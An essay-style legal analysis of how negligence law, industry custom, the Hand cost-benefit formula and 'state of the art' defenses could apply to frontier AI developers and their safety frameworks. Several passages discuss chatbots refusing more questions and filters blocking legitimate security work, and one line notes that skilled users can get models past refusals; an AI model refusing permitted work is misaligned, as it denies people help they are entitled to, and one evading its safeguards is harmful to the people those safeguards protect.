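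Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and OpenAI was second with 33. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and NVIDIA each 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

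| Area | Lowest | Median | Highest | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

A few practices are common enough to call customs. Ten of the twelve companies score at least 50 percent for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Most others are followed much less consistently. Eight frameworks score zero for having an executive in charge of risk, seven for internal audit, and nine for looking for kinds of danger not already on the company's list. None promises outside evaluators that they can write their reports independently and without suppression.

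This is close to what Hand saw among the tugs, only some of which had radios. An injured person could point to G42's promise of yearly external audits, or NVIDIA's of regular safety drills, to show that such measures are possible. But in the tug case, the captain of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast. It would be much harder to prove that a risk officer or an audit would have stopped a particular attack.

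The peer ceiling also shows how far the whole industry might be lagging. A company that copied every rival's best provision would score three times the median but still get only about half marks. Hand's criticism, however, was about devices that were already available. Good governance practices are available, since banks and airlines have had risk committees and auditors for decades, but most AI companies have not adopted them. In risk analysis, where the ceiling is only 39 percent, the necessary methods may not exist yet. A court could fairly blame a developer for gaps in governance, but not so easily for gaps in risk analysis. Some regulators require the best available technology, whatever most companies use.

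The scores measure companies' promises, and their conduct may be better or worse. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its test results, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing such results. Of the 65 top scores, 16 belong to companies outside the frontier, which can make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to keep them. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. The results are already somewhat out of date because they use Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to pause on its own.

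The twelve companies are also probably better than average. Six others promised a framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published one at the time of the research, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. If a court counted every developer of advanced models, typical practice would look weaker still.

### How custom can move the law

Companies change their customs because of what they expect courts to decide, and the new customs then influence later decisions. Gibson calls this "doctrinal feedback".

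He starts with a doctor who examines a swollen lymph node and is nearly certain it is only infected. Reasonable care is a vague standard, and a missed cancer could lead to a large jury award. An ultrasound costs her almost nothing, so she orders one although she thinks it is unnecessary. Other doctors do the same for the same reason. Once most of them order ultrasounds, courts that define reasonable care by custom will treat the ultrasound as part of it. A doctor who wants to be safe from liability must now do something extra, perhaps a biopsy, and the cycle can start again.

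Gibson's main evidence is the electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labor. Doctors used to listen at intervals with a stethoscope. Electronic monitors came into use around 1970, and their makers and supporters expected them to prevent deaths and brain damage. In 1976 a researcher who hoped to persuade reluctant mothers to accept the monitors ran the first randomized trial and found that they did not improve results. Nearly all later trials had the same result. The monitors reduced seizures in newborns, but those seizures did not seem to cause lasting harm, and the monitors also led to more caesarean deliveries. One study estimated that doctors would perform 2,324 unnecessary interventions for every one that might prevent cerebral palsy.

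Use of the monitors kept growing anyway, from 43 percent of American births in 1980 to 62 percent in 1988 and 85 percent in 2002. Juries had awarded very large sums in some cases where doctors had monitored badly or not at all, and by 1987 medical researchers described the monitors as the accepted standard of care. Even doctors who publicly favored the stethoscope admitted they would keep using the monitors.

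This is good evidence that the law can keep a wasteful precaution in place, but weaker evidence that the law created it. Gibson acknowledges that manufacturers promoted the monitors and that doctors at first sincerely believed in them. He also chose medicine because courts defer to custom more there than in other fields, so the effect should be smaller elsewhere.

A little algebra shows how much the deference matters. Gibson's account is in words, but suppose that courts would require a level of care *s\** if they ignored custom, and that they give custom a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the current standard is *s* and everyone takes a fraction *m* more care than it requires, the next standard is

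s′ = (1 − w)s\* + w(1 + m)s

When courts defer completely to custom, *w* is 1. If everyone then exceeds the standard by 10 percent each round, the standard nearly doubles in seven rounds, and if everyone falls short by 10 percent, it drops by more than half. When courts give custom half the weight, the standard settles about 11 percent above *s\** if everyone exceeds it and about 9 percent below *s\** if everyone falls short. Hand's rule therefore limits the drift in both directions, provided that courts make their own judgment.

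### Which way AI custom is likely to pull

Gibson mentions the downward version only briefly, because doctors had strong reasons to do too much. He relies on earlier work by John Calfee and Richard Craswell, who showed that people tend to do less than a vague rule requires when they gain a lot from doing less and have a good chance of escaping liability. Both conditions seem to hold for the most severe AI risks. A developer that spends another two months on safety testing may lose customers to a rival, whereas a doctor can usually charge for an extra scan. Large disasters are rare, and an injured person may struggle to prove that a missing safeguard caused one. By contrast, almost nine in ten American obstetricians and gynecologists reported being sued at some point in their careers.

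For more familiar harms, following rivals may make developers more cautious. After the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, a chatbot company can add warnings or have its chatbot refuse more questions at little cost. If every company does so, courts may come to expect it, even if some of the refusals keep people from useful help. The same developer could be too cautious in conversations that lead to lawsuits while doing too little to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

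No court has yet started the downward loop for frontier AI, but some companies have written a version of it into their own rules by judging a model on its marginal risk compared with rivals' models. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored allowed the company to consider weaker safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created most of the risk. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, one company's lower standard then becomes the baseline for the others. Anthropic's promise to match rivals' better safeguards would raise the baseline, but only if a rival adopts them first.

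The companies have a reasonable defense for matching their rivals. A developer that keeps expensive safeguards while its competitors release equally dangerous models without them may lose business and barely reduce the danger to the public. But this is a reason to require safeguards of all competitors at once, which a negligence suit does poorly. In The T.J. Hooper, Judge Learned Hand could hold one tug owner liable for two barges lost by tugs without working radios, and other owners could then buy radios cheaply. A court could correct AI companies' customs only after somebody had been harmed, and perhaps years after those customs had become established.

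## What does weighing cost against risk say when capability grows?

If industry custom doesn't settle which precautions were reasonable, a court needs another test. Judge Hand offered one in a dispute over a sunken barge, fifteen years after the case of the tugs without working radios.

### The barge with nobody aboard

On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour owned by the United States government. Five other barges were tied in a row beyond it, extending into the river. The tug *Carroll* came to pull a barge out from the next pier, but a line between the two groups of barges blocked its way. A deckhand and a harbormaster from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s mooring lines until they were satisfied, then removed the line blocking the tug. The tug had backed away only about 75 feet when all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker,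 whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom, and the barge sank.

Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, its attendant, had gone ashore the previous afternoon and later made up a story to explain his absence.

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of its own loss because the bargee was away. Earlier cases gave no general rule, and Hand thought there could not be one. The owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

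B < PL

This is the Hand calculus, though Hand put no numbers into it. He noted that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded, but also that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that, in a harbor full of wartime traffic, the owner should have had somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking, and the tug's owner and charterer bore the rest.

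The barge owner was at fault for not guarding against other people's carelessness. Barnes and McCool use the case in *Reasonable Care in Tort Law* to show that courts often require this when the carelessness is foreseeable, even though many judges say that nobody has to anticipate another's negligence. An AI developer is in much the same position when a careless customer causes harm. The argument is less certain when a criminal causes the harm.

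According to *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, a scholar named Terry had drawn similar factors from a close study of the cases decades before the formula appeared. The current *Restatement*, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, also lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary considerations. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, reports that courts in most American states accept this kind of balancing and that none clearly rejects it. Judges and scholars use this balancing to explain negligence, but jurors are usually told only to ask what a reasonable person would have done.

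### One more safeguard at a time

Read literally, B < PL compares the cost of a precaution with the total expected harm. That comparison is right only if the precaution removes the danger completely, and few do. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) therefore defines a precaution's benefit as the amount by which it reduces expected harm. A filter that costs $5 million and cuts expected harm from $100 million to $98 million fails the test because its benefit is only $2 million, even though the total expected harm is large.

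Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, quoted in Waisman (2016), state the economists' rule that a company should take a precaution when its marginal benefits exceed its marginal costs. By this rule, a developer should keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost as much as the harm it would prevent.

Shavell (2002) illustrates the rule in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* with an accident that causes a loss of 100. The last column below doubles the loss and keeps everything else the same.

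| Level of care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost, loss of 100 | Total cost, loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 30 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 23 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 22 |

When the potential loss is 100, moderate care is best, because moving to high care would cost another 3 and reduce the expected loss by only 2. When the potential loss is 200, the same step reduces the expected loss by 4, so high care is best. Even with that extra care, the remaining expected loss is 16, up from 10 when the potential loss was 100 and care was moderate.

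### A tenfold rise in danger

To see when this happens, let D be the expected harm from a model without safeguards, x the number of units of safeguards the developer buys, and c the cost of each unit. Let g(x) be the fraction of the harm that remains after x units. The total cost to society is

cx + D g(x)

This is lowest when one more unit would cost exactly what it saves:

c = −D g′(x)

Here g′(x) is the slope of g, which is negative because safeguards reduce the risk. The residual risk, R, is D g(x). Substituting gives

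R = c / h(x), where h(x) = −g′(x)/g(x)

This h is the fraction of the remaining risk that the next unit removes, measured as a rate. It is unrelated to the h that stood for harm in an earlier formula.

D has dropped out, except that it affects how many units the developer buys. For example, a $10 million safeguard that would remove 1 percent of the remaining risk is worth buying as long as at least $1 billion of expected harm is left, whether the harm started at $2 billion or $2 trillion.

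If safeguards cost $10 million a unit and each unit halves the remaining risk, h is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, however many units the developer has already bought. Independent layers of protection might work like this, if each stopped half the attacks that got past the others. Alternatively, x units might leave 1/x of the original risk, so that 10 units leave a tenth and 20 leave a twentieth. Each new unit then removes a smaller fraction of the remaining risk than the one before, as could happen if the first safeguards stop amateurs and the later ones have to stop experts. The table gives the cheapest combination in each case, in millions of dollars.

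| How safeguards work | Harm without safeguards (D) | Cost per unit (c) | Units bought | Spending | Residual risk (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit halves the risk | 1,000 | 10 | 6.1 | 61 | 14.4 |
| Each unit halves the risk | 10,000 | 10 | 9.4 | 94 | 14.4 |
| Same, at half the price | 1,000 | 5 | 7.1 | 36 | 7.2 |
| Same, at half the price | 10,000 | 5 | 10.4 | 52 | 7.2 |
| x units leave 1/x | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
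| x units leave 1/x | 10,000 | 10 | 31.6 | 316 | 316 |

A tenfold rise in danger increases the care required in every case. Residual risk stays level when each unit of care halves the risk, and more than triples when care has diminishing returns. In this table, residual risk falls only when the price of care falls. Halving the price halves the residual risk, and the developer also spends less.

Residual risk can also fall as initial harm grows, if later safeguards remove larger fractions of the risk than earlier ones. Six units, again at $10 million each, might cut the remaining risk by 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 percent in turn. With $1 billion of initial harm, only the first five are worth buying, the fifth just barely, and $1.2 million of risk remains. With $10 billion, all six are worth buying and only $0.6 million remains. Some safeguards may work this way because they depend on each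 other. For example, a filter is of little use while thieves can copy the model and run it without the filter.

So the calculus strongly supports requiring more safeguards for more dangerous models, but only conditionally supports the view that society should accept less residual risk. Where safeguards have diminishing returns, it conflicts with a rule that residual risk must never rise. In the last row, a developer required to hold residual risk at $100 million would need 100 units of safeguards, costing $1 billion. That is $684 million more than is optimal under the calculus, to prevent another $216 million of harm.

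These figures assume that the safeguards remain as effective when the model becomes more capable. If the more capable model also gives attackers better ways around them, h falls and the residual risk grows.

The residual risk also depends on whether a safeguard's cost grows with use. When ten times as many people use a model and misuse grows in proportion, D rises tenfold. A safeguard that the developer pays for once, such as better training, costs no more than before, so in the halving case the yearly residual risk stays at $14.4 million and the risk per user drops to a tenth. A safeguard that runs on every conversation costs ten times as much, so the developer buys the same 6.1 units as before and the yearly residual risk rises to $144 million.

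### Lost usefulness is a cost too

*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the calculus to AI by counting filters, human oversight and limits on what an AI agent may start on its own as part of B. The engineering expense may be the smaller part of that burden. A filter that stops people from writing malware will also stop some security staff from testing their own systems, which is a loss to them even if the developer loses nothing.

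Courts can count such losses. Gilles says that costs "of any and every kind" belong in B, and in *Carroll Towing* they included the bargee's loss of freedom to go ashore. But the usual statement of the formula covers only the costs to the person who takes the precaution. Perry (2024) calls leaving out the costs to everyone else a fundamental flaw.

Including the value of the useful work that safeguards block could change the answer a great deal, because a more capable model does more valuable work. Suppose each $10 million unit of safeguards consists of $4 million of engineering and $6 million of blocked work. The successor model is ten times as dangerous, and its work is worth ten times as much. If the safeguard still blocks the same share of that work, a unit costs $64 million, of which $60 million is blocked work. In the case where each unit halves the risk, the developer should buy 6.8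 units, barely more than the 6.1 it bought for the older model, and the residual risk rises from $14.4 million to $92 million.

This is the best economic argument against a bar that tightens with capability, but it depends heavily on the words "the same share". A safeguard that blocks only requests for help with nerve agents loses very little, no matter how good the model becomes at everything else. This gives developers a reason to make their safeguards more precise as well as stronger.

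Developers may also exaggerate the benefits of their systems. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects them to argue that AI agents are so useful that even large-scale risks are small by comparison. It warns against assuming that developers can predict the benefits accurately when their lawyers will say that the harms were impossible to predict. A court could reasonably ask for the same quality of evidence for benefits as for harms. Benefits spread across society are even harder to measure than a customer's lost work.

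### When the reasonable choice is not to release

A developer can use the marginal rule to choose the best set of safeguards for a model it is going to release, but not to decide whether to release it. Release is a good idea only if its value exceeds the cost of the safeguards plus the residual risk.

Suppose a release is worth $400 million more than the best alternative, such as leaving customers with the previous model. In the diminishing-returns case, a model with $1 billion of initial expected harm costs society $200 million after the best safeguards, so it is worth releasing. At $4 billion of initial expected harm, the cost is $400 million, the break-even point. At $10 billion, the cost is $632 million, and the developer should withhold the model. The acceptable residual risk therefore rises with initial expected harm up to the break-even point, then drops to zero. If the price of safeguards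 later fell from $10 million to $2 million a unit, the cost of the $10 billion model would fall to $283 million, and it would be worth releasing.

Negligence courts rarely reason this way. Weil notes in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that courts could in principle treat not making a car trip as one more precaution, but they don't because they would struggle to value the trip. They also seldom ask whether someone should have chosen a safer way of doing the same thing, such as driving a small car instead of a large one. The equivalent for AI would be using a less capable model for work that doesn't need the best one. Posner, the most prominent defender of the calculus, accepts this limit. He wrote that the formula, taken literally, would require courts to ask whether canals should replace railroads, and he did not expect them to try. This leaves a gap in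 negligence law that strict liability might fill.

Lord Reid went further in *Bolton v Stone*, the case about the cricket ball, and would not have taken the difficulty of precautions into account at all. If a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, he said, it should not play there. The club won only because the risk was extremely small. Fifteen years later, in *Wagon Mound*, he said that expense could be a valid reason for neglecting a small risk. The two opinions are hard to reconcile unless expense counts only when the risk is small. On that reading, a developer could cite expense as a reason for leaving a small risk in place, but would have to withhold a model whose remaining risk is substantial.

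### Nobody knows the probabilities

Hand himself doubted that anyone could do the calculation. In a 1949 case that Gilles quotes, he wrote that care is the only one of the three factors "ever susceptible of quantitative estimate, and often it is not". He added that statistics on the probability of an accident might help in theory but are never available.

In easy cases this hardly matters. Nobody needed to know the exact chance of a harbor fire to see that closing a valve was worthwhile. In harder cases, which frontier AI has, the safeguard is expensive and estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten or more. The effect of such an error again depends on the safeguards. When each unit of care halves the risk, a tenfold error in D changes the right amount of care by 3.3 units, or $33 million. With diminishing returns, it changes the right spending by a factor of about three.

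Someone who is unsure about D should use its probability-weighted average, which can be far from the most likely value. If there is a 90 percent chance that D is $100 million and a 10 percent chance that it is $10 billion, the average is $1.09 billion. In the halving case, that average justifies 6.2 units, but a developer that planned for the most likely value would buy 2.8.

Even the expected loss may be too low a figure to plan for. In *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, Markovits objects that the standard formula, B < PL, ignores how widely the possible losses are spread. Most people would rather lose $1,000 for certain than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million, although the expected loss is the same. The formula therefore undervalues safeguards that remove the worst outcomes, and a company that leaves one out will sometimes not count as negligent under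 it.

Weighing cost against risk fails when the possible loss is infinite, because any probability above zero then justifies any precaution, and the method cannot rank two options that each carry some tiny chance of the same end. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) considers a request for a court order against a particle collider that might, on some theories, destroy the Earth, and discusses the Hand formula under the heading "Cost-Benefit Analysis Blows Up". Using a very large finite number avoids the paradox but makes the answer depend even more on the safeguards. Raising D from $10 billion to a million times that amount increases the right spending from $94 million to $294 million in the halving case. With diminishing returns, it rises to $316 billion. How much to spend on preventing human extinction can therefore depend on the engineering question of how quickly spending on safeguards reduces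 the risk.

*Operational Agency* suggests that an AI system's own internal risk assessments could supply better estimates of the probabilities and losses, and that injured people could obtain those assessments as evidence. That seems optimistic for rare disasters, because a system that can predict whether its next action will succeed may still have no sound basis for predicting how often terrorists will try to misuse it.

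### Who else is taking care?

A safeguard's benefit also depends on what other people have done. *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2002) gives an example in which a $1,000 accident has a 1 in 10 chance of happening. The injurer can prevent it for $60, or the victim can halve the chance for $40. If neither acts, both fail the test. But if the victim has already spent $40, the injurer's $60 would prevent only $50 of expected loss, so the injurer can lawfully do nothing. Society then bears an expected cost of $90, when $60 would have prevented the accident entirely.

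A developer could make the injurer's argument when hospitals and banks have already paid for better defenses against hacking. The standard economic answer is to judge each side as though the other had taken the efficient amount of care. If a change to the model would have been cheaper than thousands of separate defenses, the developer should have made it, even though its customers and potential victims were careful. A court would need to know what everyone's best precautions were, which would be hard to determine in a case about software.

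### More harm than a company can pay for

Even if a court could set the right level of care, a company might not find it worthwhile to comply, because an injurer who cannot pay for the whole loss has less to fear from causing it. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem.

In the halving case with $10 billion of expected harm, carelessness is cheaper for a company that can pay for only a tenth of the damage from any accident. Reasonable care costs the company $94 million, after which it owes nothing. Spending only $61 million is negligent, but bankruptcy limits its expected payments to $14 million, so it saves $19 million overall. The public then faces $144 million of expected harm, ten times what would remain with reasonable care. The shortfall in care grows as models become more dangerous, unless the company's assets grow as fast.

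Liability is a weaker incentive when the harm is death, even for a company that can pay the damages. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* points out that damages are not meant to cover what the life was worth to the person who died. It concludes that direct regulation has to make up for what negligence law cannot repair.

### Should a company trade lives against money?

In the 1970s Ford left an $11 safety feature out of its Pinto, a car whose fuel system could explode in a crash. According to *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, Ford argued that adding the feature to every car would cost $137 million and prevent only $49.5 million of harm. Ford passed the Hand test on those figures, but the jury still found it negligent. Product liability lawyers concluded that a manufacturer should almost never tell a jury it kept a dangerous feature to save money. An AI developer that wrote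 down a calculation like the ones above would take a similar risk.

Gregory Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, argues that the jurors were acting on a sound moral idea, though they may instead have misunderstood the economics. A company can pay for a dented car afterwards but cannot give back a life, so it has to treat people fairly when it puts them at risk. It is unfair to expose someone to a devastating injury for benefits that are trivial to each person who receives them, however many people benefit. Keating (2019), in *Between absolutism and efficiency*, borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a television technician is trapped in agony under a fallen transmission tower. Adding up small pleasures could justify leaving him there until millions of viewers have finished watching a World Cup match.

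American statutes contain two standards stricter than cost-benefit analysis. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, calls them safe and feasible precaution. The law on pesticide residues in food uses safe precaution, requiring a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", whatever the cost. Feasible precaution, common in workplace safety rules, requires a company to reduce significant risks as far as it can without the cost endangering the long-run health of the activity.

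The halving case shows the difference. Under the calculus, the developer stops at 9.4 units, leaving $14.4 million of expected harm a year. That is about three deaths if each counts as $5 million, Keating's illustrative figure. Suppose the developer could afford 20 units and still thrive. The additional units would cost another $106 million and remove practically all the remaining risk. Feasible precaution would require them, unless the remaining risk became insignificant along the way.

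Economists reply that this wastes lives as well as money. At $5 million a life, spending $106 million on cheaper safety measures would save 21 people instead of three. Keating cites Guido Calabresi, a leading tort scholar who worried about this, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who argue that putting fairness ahead of welfare makes people worse off overall. Masur and Posner, in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, conclude that the feasible standard produces both too much regulation and too little. It may require a rich industry to buy safeguards that do almost no good, yet let a struggling one keep a serious danger because removing it would put the industry out of business. Driesen (2011) defends the standard against their criticism.

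Keating thinks the economists' logic leads to strange conclusions. By one statistician's figures, being unmarried shortens a man's life expectancy more than smoking does, so a rational government would apparently open dating agencies before it regulated dangerous products. He says he does not want to forbid all trade-offs, though. In a case he discusses, a court excused a power company for not installing devices to protect telephone users from a loud noise, because the devices would have made a broken line more likely to electrocute pedestrians. The court was comparing one danger with another, rather than a danger with profit. A developer could likewise defend leaving out a filter that would have denied help to more hospital security teams than hackers.

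The economists' reply is strongest when one body controls the whole budget, as a health ministry does. It is weaker for a company. If a developer saves $106 million on safeguards, nothing obliges it to spend the money on saving 21 other people, and it will probably buy more computing power. When applied to AI, Keating's standard is weakest on the question of which activity has to survive. Safeguards that would make one model unviable might be easily affordable for its developer, and a burden that ruined a small company might not threaten the industry. The standard would require much more if "the activity" meant frontier AI as a whole. It would also become stricter as the industry grew richer, even if safeguards got no cheaper, which would never happen under the Hand calculus.

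*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes a compromise that starts by comparing the largest burden on any one person with the largest expected loss to any one person. This explains the Pinto verdict well, since $11 is very little beside one driver's risk of burning to death. It helps less with the catastrophes that worry AI companies' critics. Divided among the world's population, $14.4 million of expected harm is about a fifth of a cent per person, and $106 million of extra safeguards divided among 700 million users is about 15 cents each. No individual on either side has much at stake, so the decision again depends on comparing the totals.

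## When does "state of the art" demand more, and when does it excuse?

A developer can weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefit only once people have recognized the danger and know how to build the safeguard. Lawyers call the best knowledge or technology available at a given time the "state of the art". Companies usually raise it as a defense, arguing that nobody could have known about the danger, or removed it, when they sold the product. Legislators use the same phrase, or a similar one, to require companies to keep up with it.

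The state-of-the-art defense has some appeal. Ausness (2012), in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, points out that the Wright brothers' first airplane had no seat belts, brakes or landing gear. Nobody would call the brothers careless for that, though it would be careless to sell such an airplane today. Ausness also found that American courts have given "state of the art" at least four meanings: an industry's custom, the published standards of independent bodies, government regulations, and whatever knowledge or technology was reasonably feasible at the time. Custom can lag years behind what is feasible, so a company has an easier standard to meet if it persuades a judge to use the first meaning instead of the last.

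### The reactor at Kalkar

Germany's Constitutional Court ranked the possible benchmarks in 1978. In 1972, the authorities had granted the first construction permit for a prototype fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have it revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a plant to be licensed only if its operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have written more concrete criteria for something so dangerous.

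In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Constitutional Court upheld the law and described three ways of tying a legal duty to technical progress. The last column below applies them to AI.

| Benchmark | What officials and judges have to find out | When a new AI safeguard would become compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognized technical rules | What most practicing engineers accept | After most developers had accepted it |
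| State of the art | Which advanced methods exist, accepted or not | Once somebody had made it work |
| Existing science and technology | What current research shows to be necessary | Once research showed the need for it |

The first benchmark is the easiest to apply but lags behind technology. The second avoids the lag but leads to harder factual disputes. Germany still uses the scale. According to *Standardization and the state of the art*, by KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, two current safety ordinances define the second benchmark by advanced methods, particularly comparable ones that have already succeeded in practice. Under such a rule, a developer might have to adopt a filter that had worked for one competitor, even if the others hadn't adopted it yet.

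At the strictest level, the law tightens without being amended. If scientists discover a new way for a reactor to fail, the discovery becomes part of existing scientific knowledge, and the next applicant has to guard against it. The German Constitutional Court called this a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It thought that rigid rules, if parliament could write them at all, would hold back both engineering and safety, so it accepted some legal uncertainty instead. It left the constant adjusting to the executive, which it considered better equipped than parliament.

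On residual risk, the court held that officials could license a plant without being absolutely certain that it would never cause damage. But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the possible harm, the lower it had to be. This strongly supports demanding more safeguards of more dangerous models. It doesn't settle whether the public should face less risk overall, because the court did not specify how much lower the probability had to be.

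The strictest benchmark is hard to apply to a young science. If researchers believe that a safe release requires a method nobody has invented yet, an official could treat the benchmark as a ban, while a developer could argue that such unsettled research establishes no requirement at all. The middle benchmark, whose wording the EU's code of practice for AI borrows, avoids this dispute because it requires only safeguards that exist.

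### Dangers nobody could have discovered

American courts have mostly considered "state of the art" as a defense to strict product liability. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers who had handled asbestos insulation since the 1930s sued its manufacturers for not warning them. The manufacturers answered that doctors had not recognized the danger of low exposures until the 1960s. New Jersey's Supreme Court assumed this was true and still refused to allow the defense. It reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, not on whether anyone was to blame. It added that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and would do more safety research if they had to pay for dangers they had failed to find. The judges also doubted that jurors could work out what scientists might have discovered decades earlier.

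Ausness objects that manufacturers often cannot control how fast safety technology develops, because progress in one industry depends on inventions in others. This objection is weaker for frontier AI developers, who do much of the safety research on their own models and decide how much of it to fund. If ignorance is a complete defense, a developer may strengthen its defense by funding less of this research.

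Most courts nevertheless rejected *Beshada*, and critics said it imposed an impossible burden that would bankrupt companies. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey court limited the decision to its own facts. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, said he had given her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and the end of 1963 to prevent infections. Her teeth turned gray. Studies of related drugs went back to 1956, but the early ones mostly concerned laboratory animals or patients on massive doses. In November 1962 the manufacturer proposed a warning about discolored teeth for all its drugs in this family. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replied that there was practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin in particular, and the company sold it without the warning until December 1963.

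A jury found for the company, and the trial judge let the verdict stand after considering what the company could have known in 1960, when the child first took the drug. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the company plainly knew of the danger by the end of 1962 and kept selling. The court assessed the company's knowledge at the time of each distribution, so a defense that worked for 1960 sales could fail for sales in 1963. The FDA's hesitation did not excuse the company, because the judges saw nothing in the regulations that stopped it from adding a warning on its own.

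*Feldman* also limits the defense by requiring a manufacturer to keep up with research as an expert would, and to take account of complaints from doctors and customers as well as published studies. A manufacturer that pleads ignorance has to prove that the information was not reasonably available, because it knows the field best and often does the testing. If new information emerges after a sale, the manufacturer may have to notify people who already have the product. Ausness reports that a majority of courts now judge warnings by what manufacturers could foresee, as *Feldman* did.

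### Safer designs nobody had built

Sometimes everyone knows about the danger, and the dispute is over whether anyone could have designed the product to avoid it. Early product liability courts often excluded evidence on this point, reasoning that it concerned the manufacturer's conduct and not the product. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on product liability, however, an injured person in most design cases must show that a reasonable alternative design was available at the time of sale, that it would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. A commentary, *Restatement Third, Torts*, calls this by far the most controversial provision in the volume.

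How strict the test is depends on what "available" means. Ausness would let an injured person rely on a hypothetical design that no company had adopted, if it was technically and commercially feasible when the product went on sale. On that view, someone harmed by an AI model could point to a safeguard described in a research paper, if a developer could have used it at a tolerable cost.

Courts mostly treat the state of the art as one factor among several in design cases, but New Jersey's legislature has given manufacturers more protection. *After The Sale*, a guide from the law firm Riker, explains that meeting the technological state of the art at the time of sale is an absolute defense to a design claim in New Jersey, but not to a claim about warnings. Manufacturers must still warn of dangers they later discover or should discover.

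### Wiser after the event

A practical reason to judge conduct by the knowledge of its time is that nobody can act on a discovery that hasn't been made, so punishing a company for not doing so teaches other companies little about how to behave. At most, it encourages research, as the judges in *Beshada* hoped it would. Jurors, however, hear the case after the accident, when the danger looks obvious and the company has often fixed it.

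Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits the use of later safety improvements as evidence. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person cannot use it to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The drafters' notes to *Rule 407* (2010) give two reasons. The first is that a blameless company may also make repairs, so a repair is not an admission of fault. The notes cite an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 rejected the idea that because the world "gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before. The second reason, which the drafters considered more important, is that a company may hesitate to make improvements if it expects them to be used against it in court.

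The rule has limits. If the company disputes that a precaution was feasible, an injured person can use a later repair to prove that it was. Since 1997 the text has explicitly covered only measures taken after the injury, so it does not cover improvements made between the sale and the injury. States have their own versions, and in *Ault v. International Harvester* California's Supreme Court declined to apply its version to strict product liability, which matters because several leading AI developers are based there. A 1987 decision in Minnesota did apply that state's version to strict product liability, according to comments published by the Minnesota Legislature.

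### Europe's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes both uses of the state of the art in one law. It replaces a 1985 directive and, as corrected in May 2026, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. AI models already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive.

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, and DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news notice, adds that the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

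Article 11(1)(e) contains what lawyers call the development-risk defense. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. The word "objective" makes this demanding, because the company's own ignorance, or even its whole industry's, is not enough. The relevant knowledge is what existed when the product went on the market "or" while it remained within the manufacturer's control. The mention of control would serve no purpose if a developer could simply choose the earlier date, though a developer might argue that the "or" allows this.

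Article 11(1)(e) excuses only defects that nobody could discover, so it does not help a developer that knew about a weakness but could not fix it. Developers know, for instance, that skilled users can sometimes get a model to answer requests it should refuse. If that weakness leads to an injury, the developer will have to argue that the model was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

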